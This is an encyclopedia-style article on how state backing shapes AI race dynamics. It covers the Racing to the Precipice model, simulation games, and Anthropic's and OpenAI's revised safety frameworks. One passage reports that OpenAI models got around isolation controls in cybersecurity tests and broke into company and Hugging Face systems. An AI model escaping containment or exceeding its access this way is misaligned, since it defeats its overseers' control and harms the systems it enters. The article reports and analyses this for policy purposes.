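# Competition between state-backed AI programmes and private or nonprofit safety-focused developers

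## Who competes, and what state backing can change

Several organisations that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began with the stated aim of making the technology safer than other developers would. OpenAI started that way in 2015, and Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and LawZero followed between 2021 and 2025. Governments have become investors, customers and regulators in the industry, and some run their own AI projects. Government support for one developer also changes the position of the others.

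A safety-focused developer is a private or nonprofit organisation that builds AI and says it was founded at least partly to reduce AI's dangers. The term applies regardless of how well the organisation has kept to that aim. A state-backed programme is an AI effort that a government owns, funds, directs or favours. The two categories can overlap, because a government can back a safety-focused developer.

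An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities from large amounts of data, in a process called training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly all mental work. Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, accounts for much of their spending.

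Training produces model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. This is one reason Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing model theft among the company's main goals. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the model or control who uses it.

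Alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as people intend, may get harder if systems become more competent than the people supervising them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's. Anthropic also warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy systems they have no good reason to trust.

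### Organisations with a safety mission

Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are both companies, but they fund themselves differently. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, including some who had led the training of the early language model GPT-3. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross (Fortune, 2024). On its website, the company promises "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person. By late August 2026, Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion without unveiling a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

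The developers' sources of income determine where a government can apply pressure. Anthropic loses revenue if a government stops buying from it. Safe Superintelligence had no sales to lose, but it depends heavily on investors and chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took a substantial stake in the company in July 2026. Safe Superintelligence expected the money to multiply its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

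Other safety-focused developers have started as nonprofits. OpenAI's founders set it up as one in 2015 so that it would not have to earn a return for shareholders. Compute soon cost more than donors would give, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to bring in investors.

LawZero is the more recent case. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched it in Montréal in June 2025 with a technical team of just over 15 researchers. They are building Scientist AI, a system that would learn to understand the world and answer questions truthfully without acting on its own (LawZero, 2025). It could help people oversee the autonomous agents that frontier companies increasingly build. Bengio's team made LawZero a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". Its first donors were private, among them the Future of Life Institute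 and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

In September 2026 LawZero announced C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. The money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated compute in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). In a joint declaration that February, Canada and Germany had identified LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). LawZero is therefore both a safety-focused developer and a state-backed one. Whether it can stay protected from government pressure depends on the conditions of the funding and on how easily private donors could replace it. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, welcomed the investment as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms", which is a national aim as well as a safety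 aim.

Some nonprofits study or test models but do not compete to build them, so they are not developers in the sense used here. METR, a research group in California, measures what other organisations' frontier models can do, including how long a task an agent can finish without help. It can tell the public and the developers what it finds, but it has no product to withhold from a government and often needs a developer's permission to test a model before release.

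### Whether a careful developer should build at the frontier

Groups like METR study AI without building it, so people who worry about the technology need a reason to build it themselves. Anthropic gave several in 2023. It argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. It also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic added that somebody has to know how to put safety research into real products quickly.

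Another argument is that a developer at the frontier can gain influence, because it can set an example that competitors feel pressure to follow and governments will listen to it. Critics have treated this as the real core of the plan. Andy Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a set of reading notes on the company's essay, quotes a sceptical version from Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. In Habryka's account, Anthropic means to do a lot of capabilities research, win "a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous", and then simply be more careful than the others. Such a plan relies on the company's good character when commercial and political pressure on it will be greatest.

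The other objection is that one more competitor speeds everyone up. A new frontier developer bids for chips and researchers, shows rivals what is possible, and gives them a reason to release sooner. The history of the field gives this objection some support. People left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and a co-founder of OpenAI went on to found Safe Superintelligence, so concern about safety has contributed to at least three well-funded developers where there might have been one. Safe Superintelligence says it will "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Nobody can observe how fast Google or the Chinese laboratories would have moved without these three.

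Anthropic acted on the objection, at least early on. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, held it back for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That policy limits the harm only while a developer stays behind the public frontier. By 2026 the company was a leader, and it gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. Restricting access can reduce misuse, but it does less to slow a race, because rivals still learn that such a model is possible.

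The value of the bet depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is easy, fast progress does little harm, but careful developers are also less necessary. Anthropic expects its approach to contribute most in intermediate cases, where catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. If alignment is close to impossible, building frontier models is itself the danger, and Anthropic says its role would then be to gather evidence of this and warn others. The company concedes that a hopeless situation might look hopeful until very powerful systems exist. A developer that plans to stop when the evidence turns bad could therefore find out too late.

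The argument for being at the frontier also has an international form, which holds that the careful developer's whole country must stay ahead. A 2026 opinion piece in Fortune accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of stoking an arms-race narrative abroad while his company stressed safety at home, because he argues that export controls on chips are essential to slow China down. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, goes further, arguing that the more AI executives describe their products as close to weapons, the stronger the case they make for state control, and the easier it becomes for Beijing to see American developers as part of a military project. This seems right, but it does not show that the executives are wrong about the danger, and if they are right, keeping quiet would carry its own risks.

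### Five kinds of state backing

Governments can back a developer through ownership, investment, purchasing, direction or favourable legal treatment, and they often combine these. Each gives the state a different degree of control.

A state has the most control over a laboratory it owns, because it appoints the managers and sets the budget. No government owns any of the leading American developers.

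State investment includes shares, grants and subsidised compute, and it gives the state varying degrees of control. Shares may come with votes or a board seat, while a grant may come only with reporting conditions. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has a state investor.

When a government buys from an AI developer, the developer gains revenue and, in defence and intelligence work, access to classified networks that few competitors can reach. The government gains leverage over the terms of use, and that leverage grows with its share of the developer's sales.

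Direction means that officials influence what developers work on. The Cairo Review describes the Chinese practice as "state steering". Beijing has many ways to influence companies without owning them, such as model registration requirements, compute allocation and informal guidance, so it seldom needs to take one over. A government can also set a programme's goals and invite companies to join, as Washington has done with the Genesis Mission, its programme to apply AI to scientific research.

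Legal favour, meaning rules or decisions that leave one developer freer or better supplied than another, costs the government little money. US limits on the sale of advanced chips to China help American developers in this way, but such favours can disappear quickly. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, subject to a 25% fee.

### From reporting duties to seizure

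Governments can also gain power over developers they neither own nor particularly want to help. Soft nationalisation means growing government control over AI companies that remain in private hands. The idea is that a government can control the few decisions that matter for national security, such as who may use a model and when it goes on sale, without owning the company. A government that can get the decisions it wants this way has little reason to attempt outright nationalisation, which would be expensive and legally difficult. Frontier laboratories are tied to some of the world's largest companies, private investors have put enormous sums into them, and a takeover might drive away the researchers who make them valuable.

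The Cairo Review's essay sets out a likely American path in stages. The table pairs each stage with a comparable practice from another industry.

| Stage | What the government gains | Comparable US practice outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on test results, incidents and large compute clusters | The nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants |
| Conditional permission | A say over some releases, over access to dangerous capabilities and over the publication of weights | Drug makers need approval before they sell a new medicine |
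| Operational integration | Classified development, secure facilities and priority in the use of chips and power | Private contractors develop secret aircraft for the military |
| Seizure | Ownership or full control | The government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 |

The US government began by seeking more visibility into powerful AI models. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require their developers to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but his administration has since sought early access to new models through a voluntary arrangement. According to the essay, seizure is to be expected only if milder measures fail or a crisis occurs. It lists four events that could push Washington closer to seizure: a model that crosses a recognised threshold in an area such as hacking or biology,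 a major training run that officials hear about too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The stages have not happened in order. Claude was already running in classified government systems by early 2026, which is operational integration, when Washington had no settled procedure for deciding whether a developer could release a model. The label is also too broad at the lower end, since most industries have to report to regulators and few people would call them nationalised, even softly. At the upper end, the case against seizure depends on officials continuing to treat AI as an ordinary, if important, industry. A government that came to believe superintelligence was near and could threaten the country's survival might not let compensation claims or shareholder lawsuits stop it.

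### What changes when a government backs a rival

State backing affects a safety-focused developer most directly through money and compute. Anthropic observed in 2023 that the computation used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, so a developer that cannot keep raising money soon falls behind. Public money can also attract private investment. Canada promised C$240 million to Cohere, a commercial developer, and the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024) predicted that the funding would help Cohere secure enough private capital for a new multi-billion-dollar data centre. The Government of Canada (2025) later put Cohere's own project at C$725 million, about three times the public contribution.

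State backing can also take away customers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use of Claude showed how a developer that refuses certain uses can give rivals that accept them a chance to win the customer.

Legal freedom matters most when a developer releases a model. In summer 2026, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The public launch followed on July 9. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, compare this with an earlier directive that made Anthropic restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When competitors are only months apart, a developer with better relations with the US government could gain a good deal from a shorter review.

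The effect on staff and trust is harder to predict, because state backing can hurt the developer that receives it. The Cairo Review suggests that a Chinese laboratory under state ownership might lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state compute. It also predicts that some foreign customers will turn to Chinese open-weight models if Washington can change or delay access to American ones. Neither prediction has been tested much so far. If the second is right, an American safety-focused developer could lose customers abroad because of its government's decisions, even if it never asked for government support.

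## A model of the race, and how far practice bears it out

Public money can help a lagging developer catch up or a leading one pull further ahead. The effect on safety depends on how the competitors respond. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied this with a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first true AI, which the model assumes will be extremely powerful, and a team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The model doesn't distinguish between states and companies, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to competition between them.

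### How the model works

Each team has a capability at building AI, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

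A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, meaning how much worse it finds a rival's safe win than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

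Suppose that there are two teams and they know each other's capabilities. The lead is the difference between those capabilities. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − lead. It would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − lead, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). Undercutting the leader is worthwhile only if

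s − lead > s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to *s* > lead / *e*. The leader can therefore keep its safety level as high as lead / *e* without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. If lead / *e* is above 1, the leader can afford complete safety:

s = min(1, lead / e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team. It describes a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams could reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other.

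With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader cannot hold its safety level at 0.8, because the follower would get 0.5 by undercutting it and 0.4 by holding back. At 0.6 the follower would get 0.3 either way, so the leader can stop lowering its safety level there, with a 40% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. Even a leader that would be equally happy for its rival to win does better to reduce its precautions slightly at each step and stay ahead, because it can win with more precautions than the follower could. A careful developer in the lead therefore cannot make the race safe simply by wishing its rivals well. Its attitude matters more when it is behind. If the follower's enmity is no higher than 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for the leader to be completely safe.

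The table applies the formula to a careful developer with a rival behind it, and then adds state backing.

| Situation | Lead | Follower's enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state backing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| A government funds the follower | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A government funds the leader | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| A government funds the leader and the follower becomes more hostile | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

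These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure a real lead or real enmity on this scale. The danger depends on the ratio between the two, so funding the leader makes the race safer only if its lead grows by a larger proportion than the follower's enmity. In the last row, the lead has grown by two thirds but the enmity has doubled, so the race is more dangerous than it was without funding. With a lead of 0.5, the follower's enmity would have to stay below about 0.83 for the funding to make the race safer.

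State money could also help the state-backed follower overtake the careful developer. How cautious the new leader could be without losing its lead would then depend on how much the careful developer minded losing to it. In the model this can be a fairly safe outcome, but this relies on the assumption that the state-backed team wants to avoid a disaster as much as anyone else.

The payoffs also imply that the leader could reduce the chance of disaster by binding itself to complete safety, if the follower knew that the promise would hold. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower would win at a safety level of just under 0.9, because it has no reason to take more risk than it needs to. The chance of disaster would be about 10%, instead of 80% if both kept racing. This is a point in favour of promises to step aside, such as OpenAI's promise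 to assist a rival, but such a promise works only if there is no third team close behind. If a third team is 0.1 behind the second, those two race each other and the chance of disaster returns to 80%.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. They compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows all of them. In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more often skill decides the race rather than willingness to take risks. The next table shows the average chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give for a maximum of 2.

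| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, must weigh the slightly better chance of winning that comes from taking risks against the extra danger if it would have won anyway. With only two such teams, each already has an even chance of winning, so taking risks is unattractive. If each team knows only its own capability (private information), weak teams have a reason to take risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities (full information), even a very capable leader takes risks when another team is close behind. However, full information can be safer than private information when enmity and the maximum capability are both low.

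Extra teams make the race more dangerous when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and also when every team knows them all. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can slightly reduce the danger, because a large field is less likely to have a weak winner. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7% to 4.0%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge, an idea that also appears in the proposals for a single American project.

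*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. By the model's logic, most of them probably add little danger. When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and additional competitors are dangerous because they make a close second place more likely. A new national programme that stays far behind the leaders does not add to the danger. The 2026 paper treats small players as a greater danger, since those willing to ignore safety altogether might finish first. This concern is reasonable if ignoring safety saves a lot of time, but much less so if compute is the main obstacle.

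In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could plausibly argue that teams were in effect ignorant of their own capability, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now release models that their competitors can test, which is closer to the case of full information. A state programme could be more secretive. In the race model, this would reduce the risk, but the model also assumes that teams estimate their chances correctly. A government that cannot see a rival's progress might overestimate it and cut corners unnecessarily. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements depend on.

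### What later models change, and what differs for a state

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, whereas in the basic version of *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer that ignored safety procedures. Developers in the 2019 model need to complete a number of steps, and those that follow the procedures spend more and move more slowly. Bearing the risk themselves gives developers some reason to follow the procedures anyway. This assumption may fit a company selling a faulty product better than a loss of control over very powerful AI. It also suggests that state ownership could weaken caution, since a government can cover losses that would ruin a private company.

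*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) keeps the formula for full information and adds a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits. The promise could reduce enmity, because a competitor that expects to share in the benefits has less reason to mind losing. It seems better suited to rivalry between companies than between states, since a government that fears military defeat is unlikely to feel much safer because the winner will share its profits.

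States come closer to the situation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where players race however large the shared catastrophe would be and deploy their systems as if there were no danger. They do this because of what they would lose by coming second. If a government regards that loss as practically infinite, abandoning precautions to gain speed can be rational. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, fear of disaster always restrains the follower to some extent, because enmity cannot exceed 1. Governments do not always see technological rivalry in absolute terms, but they are more likely to than companies, which can usually survive losing a market.

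Another objection is that safety takes time to learn, whereas a team in the 2013 model can choose complete safety whenever it is willing to accept a lower score. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares the capability a developer has reached with the highest capability it can handle safely. The developer has to hold back when it is about to pass that limit. Racing makes holding back harder and leaves researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives. If public funding speeds up two governments' programmes equally, the lead stays the same and the 2013 formula shows no extra danger. On the 2025 paper's account the danger does increase, because both programmes reach each level of capability with less safety research behind them.

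A state also has options that a company lacks. In the 2013 model a follower can catch up only by taking fewer precautions, but a government can buy compute, restrict a rival's access to chips, steal model weights or threaten military action. It can also regulate or take over a developer in its own country. Theft is especially damaging in the model because it can reduce the lead to almost nothing, leaving the original developer unable to take precautions without falling behind. Protecting model weights therefore helps preserve the time a careful leader needs, as well as keeping the model away from criminals.

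Enmity also probably differs between pairs of competitors. A government may be hostile to a foreign programme but content to see a domestic company win. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement. Finally, a real race may have no single finish. Developers release one model after another, and several can reach a similar level at about the same time.

### Forty-three simulated races

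Simulation games can include some of the moves that the mathematical models leave out. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. Three of them ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams represented the governments of the United States and China, and two represented technology companies, which included Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu.

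Each turn covered about two years. A team could take up to two policy actions, such as imposing a regulation or launching a cyberattack, and it divided its research effort among AI technologies. Teams chose without knowing what the others were doing, and a facilitator then worked out the results, using dice where the outcome was uncertain. The technology tree ended in AI that would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did, and any team that deployed it had to roll dice to determine whether it was safe.

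No team delayed this final deployment over an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Company teams spent a good deal of time persuading governments that safety was important, then often neglected it themselves until late in the game. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing, which broadly agrees with the 2013 model's result for full information.

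In most games the governments raced through companies, for example by funding them, buying their services or setting up partnerships. Direct competition between states, which usually required nationalisation, was less common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report it in "a large minority of games" without giving an exact number. They count public-private partnerships as nationalisation, so this does not show how often a government took full ownership of a laboratory. Complete takeovers were more common on the Chinese side, where the government and company teams often planned their moves together from the start. American takeovers came late. The US government very rarely used the Defense Production Act to take control, and in many partnerships the companies kept the final decision on deployment.

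The rules contributed to this difference. A US government team that tried to nationalise a company could face extra checks that stood for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The games are therefore weak evidence of how likely a real takeover is, but they are more informative about what players did once they had a state on their side. For instance, US companies sometimes agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policy. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing.

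Those attacks complicate the third row of the table above, in which a government funds the leader and the risk falls to zero. A longer lead gives the front-runner more time for precautions, but it can also convince the other side that it has to act before it is too late. Theft complicates it too. Players stole model weights or research secrets so often that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this among the most common events in all the games. A team with strong cyber capabilities could catch up without being good at AI research.

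In the games, nationalisation could help a country coordinate its own developers, so it was not always bad for safety. The facilitators thought success was most likely when nationalisation came with an international agreement. But few games had an agreement to slow down or build the technology jointly, and at least one important team usually broke it, so the problem of coordinating between countries remained.

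The evidence has weaknesses. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they had filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and none had anything real to lose. The game had victory conditions and a last turn, which probably made deployment more tempting. It is worrying that people who knew about the danger still went ahead, but this does not show that a real developer would always do the same.

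### Anthropic gives up its unconditional pause

Companies' safety policies show how developers respond to competition. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's old approach tied safeguards to levels of AI capability and included a promise to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on whether other developers did the same.

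Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

A developer's own plans can fall well short of what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that attackers cannot use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more types of use, and to advise policymakers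 on detecting and responding to the threat.

Anthropic added reporting duties at the same time. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about dangers other developers have already created, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust is a separate body that oversees Anthropic's public mission.

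Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors are doing. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model qualifies, for example, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
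| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can strongly argue that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise is close to the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*. Anthropic will use its lead to work on safety, and the obligation ends when the lead does. A government could therefore release Anthropic from the promise by helping a competitor catch up, without dealing directly with the company. Anthropic clarified in April that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

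Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on all developers. If it paused while less careful companies continued, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful research on advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic changed the policy in anticipation of a careful developer pausing while others pressed on, and acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

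Critics see this as a problem of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also reported the opposing view of Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes and thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the beginning. Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, prefers ambitious goals that a company can revise as it learns.

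Karnofsky has a point about rules written before a company understood the systems they would cover, since a poorly chosen threshold could stop useful safety work while doing little to reduce the overall danger. But Anthropic could have revised its thresholds and still kept an unconditional promise to pause when it could not control the risk. Giving up that promise before the feared situation had arisen makes its remaining promises less credible. Rivals deciding whether to slow down have to consider that Anthropic might change its conditions again.

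### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) had already made some of the company's safeguards depend on competitors. It covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, which could greatly increase existing dangers. A model at the Critical level, which could create a new kind of threat, also needs safeguards during development.

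If another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unsafe release would increase the danger anyway, limiting how much OpenAI's own precautions could achieve.

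*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports mixed reactions to the update. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety statements were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure really governed its decisions. Other safety experts praised OpenAI for publishing the framework at all and for making its risk categories clearer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which it has trained further for a particular purpose.

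The clause is more restrained than the behaviour in the 2013 model, where the leader cuts its precautions because of what a follower could do. OpenAI has to wait until a rival has released something, so a rumour about a secret programme is not enough. It must also remain more protective than the rival, but that minimum could be very low if the rival has published the weights of a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards. Several developers could also each decide that their own adjustment makes no meaningful difference, even if all the adjustments together do.

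OpenAI faced a harder test in 2026. According to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests, and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI said that its new model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The 2025 framework requires a halt to further development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

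By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives some idea of how much compute precautions use. If two developers have similar resources, the one without such monitoring has more compute left for building better models.

OpenAI, however, says that it paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). No team in the simulation games did this. The pause is good evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which competition makes any voluntary restraint impossible. It is weaker evidence that a company would hold back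 for long, or before a serious incident had revealed the danger.

The company does not want to rely on voluntary restraint. In late November it proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. It had also decided to publish its models' perplexity scores over time, which measure how well they predict text, to give developers a common measure of progress. In the 2013 model, more information about capabilities tends to make an unregulated race more dangerous. But an agreement on thresholds is hard to enforce without that information, so publishing it is probably worth the risk if rivals sign up. The proposal left open exactly where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it.

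### Commercial pressure and pressure from states

The reasons Anthropic and OpenAI gave for changing their policies point mainly to ordinary competition. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without action by regulators, Semafor reported. OpenAI's clause refers to any frontier developer, whether or not a government supports it. The companies may also have been concerned about state-backed programmes, which can be competitors too, but they did not give that as their reason.

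Even research about rivalry between states can rely on commercial evidence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a contest in which governments are terrified of coming second. It cites researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024 as evidence that speed is already replacing safety. Those researchers were worried about commercial deadlines, so their resignations support the claim that competition can weaken safety work but do not show that competition from a foreign state had that effect.

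The evidence of state pressure would be clearer if a developer eased its safeguards after a government funded a rival, but had not done so after similar progress by a private competitor. Internal documents might also show that the funding influenced the decision. Without such evidence, it is easy to blame a foreign government for choices that a company would have made anyway to protect its sales.

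The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A government can reduce the advantage of being careless by requiring every company in its territory to take the same precautions, but it cannot impose them on foreign programmes. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, and OpenAI has called for international collaboration alongside joint action by the laboratories. Both would be harder with a state that owns its programme, because the government would be both developer and regulator, and other countries would need a way to check what it reported.

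State-backed programmes could still affect how both companies' policies apply, even if the wording stayed the same. If a programme were secret, Anthropic would struggle to get strong evidence that all its relevant competitors had contained the risk, so its promise to match their precautions might never apply. If a state-backed developer published the weights of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, OpenAI could invoke its clause on rivals' releases.

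## OpenAI's requests for government money and its promise to step aside

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the New Yorker in April 2026, after speaking with more than a hundred people close to him. They described how OpenAI's leaders had tried to raise money from governments in 2017. Much of the coverage, such as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), focused instead on whether colleagues trusted Altman.

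OpenAI was then less than two years old and still entirely a nonprofit. Its founders feared what they called an "AGI dictatorship", in which a person with sole control of the technology would become uniquely powerful. Altman said that year that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted the remark in criticising the company's later restructuring. But a nonprofit still needs money for compute, and governments were among the few possible sources of very large sums.

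### The 2017 claim about China

In the summer of 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was under way in China. To keep pace, he said, OpenAI would need the government to give it billions of dollars. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things", according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman made the claim at several meetings. After one, he told an official he would follow up with evidence, but he never did.

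*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project. One official concluded that Altman was using the claim as a "sales pitch". Altman told the New Yorker that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way. His reply leaves open whether he asked for the money and gave China as the reason.

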